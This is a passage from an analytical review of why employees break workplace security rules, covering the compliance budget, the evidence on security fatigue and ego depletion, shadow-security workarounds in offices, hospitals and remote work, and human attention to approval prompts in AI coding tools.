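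The employer's figures in the table are more sensitive to assumptions. If the rule reduced the chance of a breach by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, it would prevent only $100,000 of expected loss even in the $100 million case, and the company would be better off without it. Very few companies could use their own records to tell which reduction they were getting, because they may never have had a serious breach. Herley's complaint about missing data therefore applies even more to rare disasters. A security manager can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough loss, and employees who suspect this has happened may reasonably discount what the manager tells them.

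The $200,000 figure is also too low if employees respond as they did at NIST. Suppose some stop sending files to outside partners to avoid the approval step, and this costs the company another $200,000 in lost work. A breach would then have to cost $80 million, up from $40 million, before the rule paid for itself.

Herley's advice to concentrate security effort on the people most at risk could bring the two sides closer. If 50 of the 1,000 employees handle all the files that matter, the company can exempt the other 950. The rule then costs $10,000 in working time and is worth having even if a breach costs $5 million. The conflict remains for the 50 employees who must still comply. Each now accounts for a larger share of the risk, so complying prevents an expected personal loss of $10 a year, but that is still less than the $50 of effort.

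### How the cost changes with use

These calculations treat the effort of following a rule as fixed, but practice can reduce it. At NIST, people had the most trouble with the passwords they used least, while familiar logins became so habitual that they barely noticed them until something went wrong. One participant would gladly have practised a 20-digit password until it was automatic, if it had replaced all the others. Colnago and colleagues (2018) studied a university that introduced two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Their results suggest that people can find such a system less of a burden once they have used it.

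Repetition can also make logging in feel more burdensome. Unlocking a computer is one of the most familiar logins, yet it was one of the most common complaints at NIST. Practice makes typing the password quicker but doesn't prevent the interruption. Steves and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which each bad experience makes the next login seem worse. Sasse and colleagues call the accumulated effect "authentication fatigue" because participants said they were tired of some aspects of logging in.

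An employer should choose carefully when to ask employees how burdensome a rule is. In the first week, their answers will include the effort of learning it, which may soon disappear. A year later they will have learned it, but they may also remember every time it didn't work. Employees who gave up on the rule after one bad attempt won't have had the practice that might have made it tolerable.

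## Security fatigue and the evidence for it

The NIST employees who kept authentication diaries said they were tired of logging in, but they also reported mostly following the rules. Security fatigue, as an explanation for workarounds, claims more than that people are tired. It holds that weariness itself leads them to stop complying, even with rules that take almost no effort. The compliance budget does not easily explain why people would break such rules, since doing so saves them almost no effort.

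### The NIST interviews

Furnell and Thomson used the phrase "security fatigue" in the title of a 2009 article, but it became widely known through the 2016 NIST study. Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and Susanne Furman of NIST wrote the study with Sandra Spickard Prettyman, an independent consultant. They drew on 40 interviews with members of the public from the Washington, DC, area and central Pennsylvania. McNeil (2016), in *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, says the interviews took place from January to March 2011, more than five years before the study was published.

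The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers could follow up on answers to a set list of questions. They asked what people did online at home and at work, how they saw computer security, and which security icons, tools and terms they knew. None of the questions was about fatigue, but the team noticed signs of weariness while analysing the answers. They then went back and coded the interviews for fatigue, which means they labelled the passages where it appeared. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (2016) reports that fatigue came up in 25 of the 40 interviews and was one of the most consistent codes in the data. The comments about it filled eight single-spaced pages, according to Richardson (2016) in *Cyber Security Tip for CISOs*, a post for security executives.

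In their comments, some people said they were tired of remembering user names and passwords. One had stopped paying attention to virus warnings. Another described a website that required a login, then a picture to recognise, then a password, and said that any more obstacles would put them off. Several thought they had nothing worth stealing, including one who said a thief was welcome to an email about blueberry muffins. Others relied on the bank to protect them, or asked what one person could do when large organisations kept getting hacked.

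Stanton and his co-authors saw five characteristics of security fatigue in these remarks: resignation, a sense of lost control, fatalism, playing down of risk and avoidance of decisions. They thought that weary people put off decisions, take the easiest option, act on impulse and fail to follow security rules. They recommended limiting the number of security decisions people have to make, making the right choice simple, and keeping decisions consistent across systems. For example, if staff can log in with either a password or an identity card, and the card is both safer and more convenient, the system should offer the card first.

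The interviewers didn't ask about fatigue, so they can't have put the idea into people's heads. But the 15 people who didn't mention it may have been just as tired as the 25 who did. Even if the 40 had been a random sample of Americans, the result would be compatible with anywhere from about 47 to 76 per cent of Americans mentioning fatigue unprompted.

It is less clear that all these people were fatigued. "I'm tired of passwords" can mean that someone is worn out, or just that passwords annoy them. The remark about the muffins expresses an estimate that the expected harm is small, rather than weariness, and going by Herley's figures, such estimates are often right. (The Internet Society objects that criminals can take over a careless person's computer and use it to attack others. This is a good reason for other people to want her to be careful, but it doesn't increase her own expected loss.)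 Researchers who define fatigue to include the exhausted, the annoyed and the unconcerned will find a lot of it, but these groups probably need different remedies.

The interviews also can't show what fatigue does. The team didn't check whether the 25 people had weaker passwords than the other 15, or whether any of them had once been careful and then stopped. The cause could run the other way, since people who already consider security pointless will find its demands tiresome. And although the questions covered computers at work, the participants spoke as members of the public, who aren't disciplined for abandoning an online purchase because it requires a new account.

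### Decision fatigue and ego depletion

NIST explains that people who face more security decisions than they can manage develop decision fatigue, which leads to security fatigue. According to McNeil, Theofanos said that decisions get harder as a person makes more of them in a day, until the person avoids deciding or falls back on habit. Stanton said in ASIS International's *Pay Attention!* that people reach a point after which they have no capacity left.

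This threshold resembles the one in the compliance budget, but it concerns what people are able to do rather than what they are willing to do. Suppose a manager offers an employee £500 to check one more file at the end of a long day. An employee who was only unwilling will now check it properly, but one who has no capacity left will accept the offer and do it badly.

The idea that such a capacity can run out comes from the theory of ego depletion, which Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. They proposed that self-control works like a limited resource, so that using it on one task leaves less for the next. Decision fatigue applies the same idea to making choices. To test the theory, researchers usually give half the participants a task that requires self-control and the other half an easier version, then compare how well the two groups do on a second task.

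A 2010 analysis that pooled earlier experiments on ego depletion found an effect size (*d*) of 0.62, meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.62 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of individual scores). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had the easy first task would beat a randomly chosen "depleted" person about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if depletion did nothing. Later analyses found signs of bias in the published results and cast doubt on whether the effect was that large or existed at all.

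Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people. They fixed their methods in advance so that nobody could choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The ego-depletion effect size was 0.04, which is practically zero.

Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected to the choice of tasks. In a statement quoted in Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, they said they had felt pressed for time and had agreed to the method without considering it a definitive test. They promised their own replication with tasks that really involved self-control.

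*A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) describes a project of this kind, with tasks proposed by specialists in ego depletion. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, with an average age of 21, and each laboratory chose one of two procedures. In the first, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. Half then did the same on a second page, while the other half had to follow a new rule that depended on the neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace three geometric figures without lifting the pen. Two of the figures were impossible, and the researchers recorded how long people kept trying and how many attempts they made. In the second procedure, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, and half had to avoid any word containing A or N. They then answered questions that required careful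 estimation, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

The overall difference was 0.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. By the same calculation as before, the person with the easier first task would do better than the person with the harder one about 52 per cent of the time, or about 54 per cent at the top of the interval. The researchers also found that the data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30.

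These results don't prove that the effect is zero. The researchers excluded 30 per cent of participants under rules they had set beforehand, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using a phone. When they included everyone, the difference rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. Participants who reported more fatigue showed a larger effect. But they reported their fatigue after the second task, so some may have remembered the first as more tiring because the second had gone badly. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

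There was no doubt that the harder tasks were unpleasant. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had been given them rated their frustration at 3.81, compared with 2.04 for the others, and their fatigue at 3.29, compared with 2.89. They then did almost as well as everyone else. The two procedures also make it difficult to argue that the tasks were simply too easy. Avoiding A and N increased people's ratings of effort far more than the new crossing-out rule did, yet the later difference in performance was 0.01 with the writing task and 0.12 with the crossing-out task. (The gap between these two figures was not statistically significant, and the second tasks differed as well.)

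*Sleeping with the Enemy* (Reeves, Calic and Delfabbro, 2020) reports an online experiment on 187 employed adults that used a task closer to security behaviour than crossing out letters. The researchers tried to tire some participants with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and then had them create passwords. They found no significant relationship between depletion and the passwords people created. An experiment of this size could easily miss a small effect, but it offers no support for the depletion mechanism in security decisions, where NIST's explanation relies on it.

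These experiments all lasted minutes, while the people NIST interviewed had dealt with passwords for years. The first tasks in the large replication also demanded self-control rather than a long series of choices, so the replication tests decision fatigue only indirectly. The results leave open whether years of security demands make people weary. But they remove the main scientific reason for believing that each decision uses up a capacity that the next one needs. They also show that people can feel more tired without performing noticeably worse, which matters because the NIST study measured only what people said they felt.

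### Other reasons for giving up

One alternative explanation is habituation, in which a person responds less to a warning or prompt because it is repeated. The participant who no longer noticed virus warnings described being "desensitized", which fits habituation better than exhaustion. A habituated employee can be fully alert and still dismiss a warning because hundreds like it were followed by no harm, and she may not remember dismissing it.

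In a paper at USENIX's *Workshop on Security Fatigue* (2016), Parkin, Krol, Becker and Sasse drew on a model of human performance and error to argue that habituation is useful most of the time. Conscious attention helps people adapt to an unfamiliar security situation, but it is tiring and prone to error. Routines and automation take less effort, but people relying on them may miss a cue that calls for a different response. Theofanos of NIST partly agrees, having told ASIS International that good security has to become a habit. Habit works well for typing a password, but not for approving a request to share a file, because the answer should depend on the file.

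People may also have learned that their efforts make no difference. Theofanos gave the example of someone who changes her password every 30 days, gets hacked anyway, and concludes that changing it wasn't worth the trouble. *Confident yet Concerned* (Adama, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar concepts from privacy research. Draper and Turow describe "digital resignation" among people convinced they can't escape online surveillance. Hoffmann and colleagues describe "privacy cynicism", an attitude of powerlessness and mistrust that makes protecting one's data seem futile.

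Adama and colleagues surveyed 236 computing students in Auckland, mainly about phishing, and found two groups, one of which felt less prepared and less confident than the other but also wanted to learn more. Feeling unable to cope evidently doesn't always lead people to give up. People may give up only if they also believe that learning more wouldn't help.

A third possibility, familiar from the compliance budget, is that people hold back effort because they gain too little from it. Stanton remarked that nobody gets any feedback for doing security right. The NIST study points towards this explanation, since it found that fatigue affects how people weigh costs and benefits and strengthens their belief that following advice brings no benefit. *Security fatigue: a case study of data specialists* reverses the order, suggesting that fatigue may set in when employees' cost-benefit reasoning pushes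 them past what they can tolerate.

Observing an employee on her first morning back from a two-week holiday would help to separate these explanations. If making decisions depletes her, she should be most careful that morning and become less careful during the day. If she has become habituated, she will probably dismiss a familiar warning immediately but stop at one that looks different. If she thinks security is futile, neither the holiday nor a redesigned warning will help much, though evidence that her precautions had stopped an attack might. If she thinks the effort isn't worthwhile, an easier procedure or a reward should change her behaviour even late on a Friday. An employee could well show several of these patterns at once.

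The NIST recommendations don't all depend on depletion. Asking people to make fewer decisions saves effort whether or not deciding depletes a mental reserve, and it also reduces the repetition that leads to habituation. The recommendation of consistency is more doubtful, because if every prompt looks the same, people learn the procedure sooner but probably also stop reading sooner.

### Measuring fatigue among employees

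Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2021), in *When enough is enough*, extended the study of security fatigue to the workplace. They define it as a socio-emotional state in which someone is tired of and disillusioned with security policies and related procedures. Disillusionment matters in this definition because sleep doesn't restore a person's faith in a policy, even if it cures tiredness.

The study is based on 38 in-depth interviews with business and IT professionals, who, unlike NIST's participants, spoke about an employer's policies. The resulting model has four causes of fatigue and three consequences, set out in seven propositions for other researchers to test. The study improves on NIST's because its participants were asked directly about fatigue with workplace rules, but it doesn't measure how common fatigue is or how much it changes what employees do.

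Reeves, Delfabbro and Calic (2021), in *Encouraging Employee Engagement With Cybersecurity*, describe the same problem as a form of disengagement from work that follows overexposure to security demands or training. Researchers distinguish fatigue caused by repetitive security actions, which the CAPTCHA experiment tried to produce, from "attitudinal" fatigue, a negative view of security itself. *Factors contributing to cybersecurity fatigue* identifies attitudinal fatigue as a critical influence on compliance and lists repetitive access requests, too many security checks and a poor understanding of the risks among the causes of fatigue.

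Several surveys have since tried to measure these relationships. Most use job demands–resources theory, which holds that the demands of a job wear people down and that resources, such as technical help or freedom to decide how to work, protect them. In *Security fatigue*, Malik, Goel and Sinha (2026) analysed answers from 298 full-time employees. They argue that security demands cause stress, which gradually depletes people's capacity to regulate themselves and leaves them exhausted and cynical. The depletion they describe takes months or years, so the laboratory replications don't refute it. But a questionnaire can't directly measure the loss of this capacity, and the employees would probably have given much the same answers if they had simply become fed up.

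*Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026), a university news release on the study, adds that the employees worked in the United States and that fatigue was most likely where security got in the way of their main duties. The latter finding agrees with the research on primary tasks. The release also reports that Goel found many employees who disengage used to comply until constant demands wore them down. To confirm that sequence, researchers would have to follow the same employees from before the fatigue set in.

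*Examining formation and alleviation of information security fatigue (2024)* used data from 386 employees whose organisations had security policies. Fatigue was again associated with breaking the rules for convenience, and resources reduced both by making employees more engaged. Fatigue had less effect on employees' behaviour where organisations evaluated their security behaviour. Evaluation would probably not have helped if fatigue had left them unable to comply, so they seem to have been capable of more effort and to have made it when they were evaluated.

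Survey findings differ on what protects people. *Information security burnout*, a survey of 443 people in Vietnam, found that having too many security tasks, and requirements that were hard to access, increased burnout. Neither organisational resources nor confidence in one's own abilities reduced it. Challenging tasks did reduce it, and people with simple tasks could still burn out, which counts against the advice to make everything simple. According to Parker, however, employees in the American survey who felt confident about security were more likely to keep complying even when fatigued. Both findings about confidence could be true if it helps people keep complying without making them less tired.

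Surveys of this kind can show that employees who report fatigue also admit to breaking rules, but not that fatigue is the cause. An employee who dislikes her employer may report more of both, and one who has already decided to ignore a policy may give fatigue as a respectable excuse. Logs of what employees did would be better evidence, especially if researchers had asked about fatigue beforehand.

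### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

Software engineers now face a version of this problem in AI coding tools, many of which can ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. The required click is an enforced control, but reading the request before clicking is a procedural rule that the software can't enforce, so whether the prompt protects anything depends on the engineer's attention.

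The acceptance rate is a poor measure of that attention, because a user who reads every prompt can have the same rate as one who reads none. In an invented example, an engineer sees 200 prompts in a week and should refuse four of them. If she reads every prompt and judges each correctly, she accepts 98 per cent. If she reads none and accepts them all, she accepts 100 per cent. If she reads none but refuses four at random, she also accepts 98 per cent, but she will usually have accepted all four dangerous requests.

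The rate also depends on how often the tool prompts the reviewer. If the developer removed 180 of the harmless prompts, the perfect reviewer would accept 16 of the remaining 20, or 80 per cent. She would seem much stricter, even though she judged prompts the same way as before.

Even proof that engineers approve commands without reading them wouldn't show that they are tired. They might have stopped reading out of habit, or because the tool has been right for months. They might be working on a copy of the project where they can undo any mistake, so reading every command would be a poor use of their time. Or they might not understand the commands well enough for reading to help. Short response times are also ambiguous, since people get faster with practice as well as with indifference.

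To detect fatigue, researchers would need to know which requests an attentive engineer should refuse and whether she misses more of them as the day's prompts add up. They could insert harmless test requests that look plainly wrong, some early in a session, some late and some just after a break. If misses increased during the session and decreased after the break, that would suggest fatigue. A miss rate that was high from the start of the day and stayed high would suggest habituation, trust or a lack of understanding.

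Such test requests might improve attention as well as measure it. Carryl Baldwin, who studies lapses of vigilance at George Mason University, told ASIS International that people find it hard to stay alert for rare signals, and that researchers can restore their attention with occasional false alarms. An engineer who knows that a few of the week's prompts are tests has a reason to read them all, though each test also interrupts her work once more.

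## The workarounds employees build

The compliance budget and security fatigue both explain why an employee stops following a rule, but neither predicts what she does next. She still has to send a file to a client, for example, and may still want to keep strangers from reading it. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos and colleagues describe how employees in this position devise their own precautions. They call these practices shadow security, by analogy with "shadow IT", the programs and devices that staff use without their IT department's approval.

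### Interviews in one multinational

The company used its email newsletter to invite all staff to take part. Its chief information security officer encouraged people to volunteer and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The researchers made appointments with the first 120 people to respond, and analysed 118 interviews. The interviewees worked in the United States or Britain, in jobs from network maintenance to finance, and none ranked above middle management. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes, and each interviewee received the equivalent of $40.

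The interviewers asked people what they knew about certain security policies and how they had got on with them. Rule-breaking came up in the answers, although the interviewers hadn't asked people to admit to it. On a first reading, the researchers noticed that many rule-breakers were still trying to act securely, so they analysed the interviews again with this in mind. All three researchers coded the same ten interviews to agree on a set of categories, and one of them then applied the categories to all the interviews.

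The promise of anonymity probably made people more candid. But recruiting volunteers probably attracted people who cared about security, which may have inflated the count of 108 who said they actively protected information.

### Four kinds of obstacle

Security slowed down the work of 47 employees, and 53 said it had blocked a task altogether. Forty-three responded to such blocks with unapproved practices, and 38 made their own arrangements because IT support was slow. These workarounds were mostly responses to delays, slow approval of access, too much to remember, and controls that stopped legitimate work.

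The network often caused delays. One employee copied large files to a laptop in the morning because the connection was too slow to work on them remotely, and copied them back at the end of the day.

Slow approval led people to use each other's accounts. One new team member worked under colleagues' logins for about four months, and his own access arrived when he was about to leave. In another case, which Kirlappos reports in his thesis, a colleague was on long-term sick leave and the team needed information from that person's account to win a £6 million contract. An employee said the team knew the risks and had to do it.

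The passwords that employees struggled to remember were for systems they rarely used. They wrote these passwords down and then tried to protect the note. One employee admitted that it was "probably not too clever" to keep the list locked in a desk, usually with the laptop.

The email filter held up some work by blocking documents from outside the company. One employee had learned a trick from colleagues for getting attachments past it. Another carried two company laptops, one that allowed him to install technical software and a locked-down one for everyday work. He apparently broke no rule, but Kirlappos and colleagues expect people in his position to end up travelling with only the less restricted laptop and using it for everything.

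The number of employees who used each of these workarounds is uncertain, because Kirlappos got very different totals when he coded the same 118 interviews again for his thesis.

| Workaround | Employees, 2014 paper | Employees, 2016 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping local copies of files because of a poor connection | 12 | 39 |
| Using a colleague's account | 13 | 61 |
| Writing passwords down | 37 | 45 |
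| Other unapproved practices after a block | 43 | 7 |

The thesis defines some categories differently; for example, its figure for local copies includes files on unencrypted memory sticks. Even so, the count of shared accounts rose almost fivefold without anyone interviewing these employees again. Kirlappos thinks his totals are too low, because each person discussed only about 20 of the 47 topics on average, and someone who never mentioned sharing an account may still have done it. The interviews are good evidence that all four workarounds were familiar in this company, but not of how many people used them.

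### Unaware, unwilling or unable

An earlier paper on the same company, *Comply or die is dead*, gives three reasons why employees break security rules. Some don't know the rule or don't see what it protects against. Others understand it but find complying too burdensome. The rest can't comply, because the approved method doesn't work or they don't have access to it.

Only the second reason involves the compliance threshold. More patience wouldn't help an employee who doesn't know a rule, or one whose encrypted memory stick is too small for the file. Kirlappos's thesis describes another employee who had filled the allotted space on the company's network drive. The employee phoned for more, got 500 megabytes, and had to phone again the next month, so the easiest solution was to keep work on the laptop.

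It is hard to separate rules that are too burdensome to follow from rules that are impossible to follow. The new team member who waited four months for access could have complied by doing nothing until it was granted. When employees call compliance impossible, they usually mean that they couldn't comply and still do their job. A security manager might reply that the job should have waited. The distinction matters because explaining the risk to someone without a working tool won't enable her to comply.

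*Comply or die is dead* also reports a survey, with 1,256 responses, of how staff would resolve such conflicts. In one scenario, a group had to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission to open them, and getting it took about a week. The most popular choice, at 32.6 per cent, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose this also rated it the second most risky of the four options, so they knew it was risky. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the harm from breaking the rule as only possible.

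However, all four options broke the policy, so the survey can show which violation people preferred, but not how many would have waited a week for permission.

The paper also reports that 50 per cent of employees shared passwords and 53 per cent used personal unencrypted memory sticks for data they considered sensitive. But the same percentages appear in the thesis for a group of 30 interviews, so they seem to rest on the answers of 15 and 16 people.

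### From one file transfer to a habit

The memory sticks show how all three reasons can combine. The company wanted staff to use encrypted sticks but had issued them to only some employees. Everyone else had to request one from the IT department. According to one employee in the thesis, the request form still listed approvers whose addresses were many years out of date. Another believed that the company had received about 800 orders and turned some down because of the expense. A few people who hadn't received a stick concluded that they weren't supposed to have one.

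The employee who admitted that copying files to an ordinary stick "isn't perfect" had borrowed a colleague's encrypted stick a couple of times, when files had to go to another site. The password came with it on a sticky note. To share files with people in the same room, the employee used an ordinary stick and deleted the copy afterwards. This was a reasonable attempt to match the precaution to the risk, since a stick is more likely to go missing on a journey than between two desks.

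Deleting the files is the easiest step to forget. Another employee used an encrypted stick for trips abroad and an ordinary one in the office, where the files stayed on it until somebody deleted them. By then, the exception for an urgent transfer had become the normal way to move a file. Kirlappos describes how such a one-off solution can become standard practice in a team, and how new members then copy their more experienced colleagues. The account is plausible, but it combines remarks from different people, and nobody observed one team long enough to see a shortcut spread.

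Deleting the file also protects less than these employees thought. Ordinary deletion usually leaves the contents on the stick, and anyone who finds it can recover them with suitable software. Kirlappos and colleagues wondered whether the employee knew this, and planned further interviews to find out how people assess such risks. Other precautions also gave less protection than employees believed. Some kept sensitive files on their laptops because they thought the Windows password would protect them if someone stole the machine. When the web filter blocked a file, some downloaded it at home and brought it in, reasoning that a file that hadn't harmed their home computer was safe for the office.

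These employees guarded against the dangers they could picture, but a stick with no visible files looks empty and a computer that still works looks healthy. Many also underestimated what they had to lose, since 75 of the 118 told interviewers that the information they personally handled wasn't sensitive. Most of them presumably judged each document separately, but a competitor might learn a good deal from a whole stick of documents.

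Some of the precautions did help. One employee who had to lend a colleague a login changed the password as soon as possible afterwards. This ended the colleague's access, although the system's records would still attribute the colleague's actions to the employee. Kirlappos argues that where people won't follow the official rule anyway, shadow security protects the organisation better than plain noncompliance. This is probably true of a single file transfer, but over time an employee who believes that deleting files makes an ordinary USB stick safe may carry files on it that she would otherwise have left at the office.

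### Managers and team norms

Employees mostly learned what was acceptable from the people around them. In the 2014 analysis, 62 employees said that the company communicated too little about security, and 57 described working with their manager or colleagues to interpret its messages. Twenty-nine said that their managers controlled access to data. But the managers had no security training, and one who was responsible for financial data kept up with what was appropriate on his own initiative. Another participant described a practice as "not policy, my own best practice".

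An employee who uses an unencrypted USB stick on her own initiative knows that she might get into trouble. But if her manager has told her that this is fine as long as she deletes the file, she is following an instruction, and so is everyone else in the team. Managers at this company did accept such workarounds if staff took a precaution of this kind, so the managers' mistaken belief about deleted files became the team's rule.

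The written policy left room for password sharing because it prohibited using another employee's password "unless explicitly authorised to do so" but didn't specify who could authorise it. One employee who had shared a password with a senior manager during an emergency said that the team had always discussed such things with senior staff, who regarded them as a workaround for a policy that didn't fit the work. People who lent a login also expected colleagues to do the same for them, which made it socially harder to refuse.

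Teams passed on good habits in the same way. In one team, a member swapped the mouse buttons and turned the display upside down on any computer a colleague had left unlocked, and people soon got used to locking their screens. Another employee insisted that a line manager lock his screen. Twenty people in the 2014 analysis said that colleagues' reminders or reactions encouraged them to behave securely. A team can evidently enforce a rule without help from the security department, as long as following it takes very little effort.

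Some employees tried to change the official arrangements before settling for their own. One had raised concerns about memory sticks and about a contractor whose company laptop still contained a director's files, but said nobody listened. Eight of the 118 participants felt that such reports went unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve security. The study doesn't give the number who had reported anything, so the proportion of reports that went unanswered is unknown.

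People find it easier to justify a workaround when the security department stays silent. Once they have found a way round a rule, they also have less reason to complain about it, and Kirlappos and colleagues warn that managers may take the lack of complaints as proof that everything is well. The rule then stays unchanged, and new employees meet the same obstacle and learn the same workaround.

Kirlappos found much the same pattern in 82 interviews at a second company. When team access to the official file-sharing system was difficult to set up, 64 employees used email or outside services such as Dropbox instead. But the second company granted access to its systems faster than the first, and 43 employees said this reduced the need to share passwords. The difference suggests that workarounds depend on the particular obstacle rather than on a general disregard for rules. The second study doesn't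 independently confirm the first, though, because the same researcher asked similar questions and was looking for the same pattern.

### Hospitals

A delay that would usually put a deadline at risk in an office can put a patient at risk in a hospital. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) imply this in the subtitle of *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, "You Want My Password or a Dead Patient?" They interviewed clinicians, held focus groups, and followed people at work. Watching people mattered because workarounds were so common that they often went unnoticed, and people are unlikely to mention habits in an interview if they no longer notice them.

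Healthcare Innovation's *Study Finds Healthcare Workers Frequently Circumvent Computer Security Controls* reports that clinicians shared passwords to reach the same patients' charts efficiently, and that researchers often saw passwords written down. Some clinicians also kept "shadow notes" outside the official record. *Ethnography of Computer Security Evasions in Healthcare Settings*, a related talk by Blythe, Koppel and colleagues, describes circumvention as the norm.

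Boing Boing's *Healthcare workers prioritize helping people over information security (disaster ensues)* (2016) quotes a case from the study that shows how the pressure can arise without an emergency. Nurses at one hospital prepare patients for surgery and wheel them to the operating room, two minutes away. The operating-room staff want the time of arrival recorded to the minute, but the computer with the patient's record stays in the preparation area. When the hospital used paper, a nurse wrote down the current time plus two minutes before leaving. The electronic record doesn't accept future times, so the nurses stay logged in, turn off the monitor, take the patient to surgery, and enter the time when they get back.

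The ban on future times presumably exists to keep records accurate, and the hospital probably didn't expect it to affect logins. But it forces the nurse to return to the computer, and leaving the session open saves her from logging in again. A security department that looked only at its own rules would have trouble finding the cause of the open session. Turning off the monitor is a small piece of shadow security that hides the record from people walking past, but anyone who turns the monitor back on can use her account.

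The compliance budget also can't fully explain hospital workarounds. A nurse with endless patience for security would still lend a colleague her password if the alternative were to leave a patient untreated. She puts the patient's treatment first, and making her other security tasks easier wouldn't change that. She may still think security is important. The Security Ledger (2016) quotes the view that these "evaders" accept the need for effective controls at some level, especially in an essential service such as healthcare.

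### Working at home

People who work at home often can't see how their colleagues handle a rule, as nurses and office staff can. For *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) interviewed 20 people who worked for a single employer, 11 entirely from home and nine partly in an office, recruited through social media and personal referrals. Because people may hide their own violations, some of the questions were about why other people might use workarounds.

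Alromaih and colleagues explain participants' answers by comparing their own views of good security with what they understand their employers to want. People form their own views through past jobs, incidents, education and everyday use of technology. They comply when the two agree and the equipment works. One participant used only the company's laptop because it was powerful enough for all his work.

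When an employee and her employer agree only in part about security, she may follow her own judgement. For example, one participant broke policy by using Dropbox because the company's cloud service had limitations, but chose Dropbox partly because it required a login. Where employers had no rule, some people took extra precautions, such as using a shredder at home. Alromaih and colleagues count these precautions as shadow security too, although these people weren't working around a rule.

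When the two sets of ideas have little in common, employees do what is convenient. One company restricted printing so tightly that employees emailed documents to their personal accounts to print them. The participant who described this knew it was risky. Another person used the company's secure connection only occasionally because it was slow and because he believed his employer used it to monitor him. A faster connection or a reminder about hackers would not address his concern about monitoring.

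Working alone can encourage workarounds. A participant said that in theory he could always ask for help on the company's chat, but in practice people working alone try things they wouldn't try on their own in the office. People at home can still pick up bad habits from colleagues, however. One participant began sharing work documents on WhatsApp, against the rules, because colleagues did. Remote workers may therefore miss out on a colleague's help with the approved tool while still learning the team's shortcuts.

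The study can't establish how strong this effect is. Alromaih and colleagues saw no significant differences between people who worked entirely from home and those who sometimes went to the office. If isolation mattered a lot, the first group might use more workarounds, but 11 interviews in that group and nine in the other are too few to tell. The participants also worked for different organisations, and the researchers relied on their descriptions of the policies. Some participants may have thought they were breaking rules that didn't exist or following rules that their employer had dropped.

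An AI chatbot that an employer hasn't approved is also shadow IT. Obeying a ban on it is a different burden from those described so far, because the ban takes away a faster way of working instead of adding steps. Suppose an employee needs three hours to summarise a confidential contract herself, or 40 minutes if a chatbot writes the summary and she checks it. She loses two hours and 20 minutes by obeying the ban. If a better chatbot cuts the checking to 20 minutes, her loss grows to two hours and 40 minutes, even though the rule hasn't changed.

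She might remove the client's name before pasting in the contract. Like deleting a file from a memory stick, this guards against the danger easiest to picture. But the terms of the contract may still identify the client, and she has still sent the text to an outside company her employer never approved to receive it.

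## How the explanation fares against its rivals

An employee who stops encrypting customer files may have run out of patience with security, but she may instead be tired, think encryption isn't worth the trouble, or have noticed that nobody else in her team bothers. To tell them apart, researchers need a situation in which the explanations predict different behaviour.

### What each account predicts

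At the invented insurance company, the employee encrypted customer files until the company also made her label every document, which pushed her total burden past her limit. The compliance budget therefore implies that an unrelated new burden can lower compliance with an existing rule. If employees instead judge each rule separately, as a plain cost-benefit account assumes, the labels should not affect whether she encrypts, because they change neither the burden nor the benefit of encryption.

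If fatigue is the cause, one rule can also affect compliance with another, but compliance should decline gradually as the prompts add up, and perhaps recover after a rest. It should decline even for easy rules, such as locking the screen, whereas under the compliance budget the employee has no reason to drop a rule that takes so little effort.

If encryption is a habit, the labels may make no difference for a long time, because she encrypts files without weighing anything up. The habit and compliance budget explanations differ most clearly when the company withdraws the labels. Her burden then falls back below her limit, so the compliance budget implies that she will start encrypting again. But after months of sending files unencrypted, she may keep doing so out of habit.

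| Account | Encryption after the labels arrive | Encryption after the company withdraws them |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance budget | Falls among employees close to their limit | Recovers |
| Plain cost-benefit | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |
| Security fatigue | Declines gradually, along with easier rules | Recovers with rest, unless employees have become disillusioned |
| Habit | Hardly changes at first | Stays low among employees who had stopped |

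A fall in encryption after the labels arrived would support the compliance budget, but not conclusively, because a plain cost-benefit account could predict the same fall. If labelling took half an hour a day, the employee would have less time for everything else, so she would have to give up more important work to encrypt. To rule this out, researchers would need to add a burden that is irritating but quick, or lighten people's other work to make up for the lost time.

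### How response cost compares with other factors

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask employees how much effort, time or inconvenience complying involves (the response cost), what they and their colleagues think of the rules, and whether they comply or intend to. A meta-analysis pools the results of many such studies.

Cram, D’Arcy and Proudfoot (2019), in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, drew on 95 empirical papers to resolve what they call a "theoretical stalemate" between competing explanations of compliance. In an earlier, smaller meta-analysis with almost the same title, Cram, Proudfoot and D’Arcy (2017) pooled 25 studies and calculated an average effect size for each of 17 factors. The effect sizes can be read roughly as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last column below converts them to percentages,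 assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A factor unrelated to compliance would have a figure of 50 per cent.

| Factor | Effect size | Chance that an employee who scores above average on it also complies more than average |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to complying | 0.571 | 69% |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.543 | 68% |
| Normative beliefs (what others expect) | 0.536 | 68% |
| Certainty of detection | 0.411 | 63% |
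| Expectation of punishment | 0.325 | 61% |
| Severity of punishment | 0.111 | 54% |
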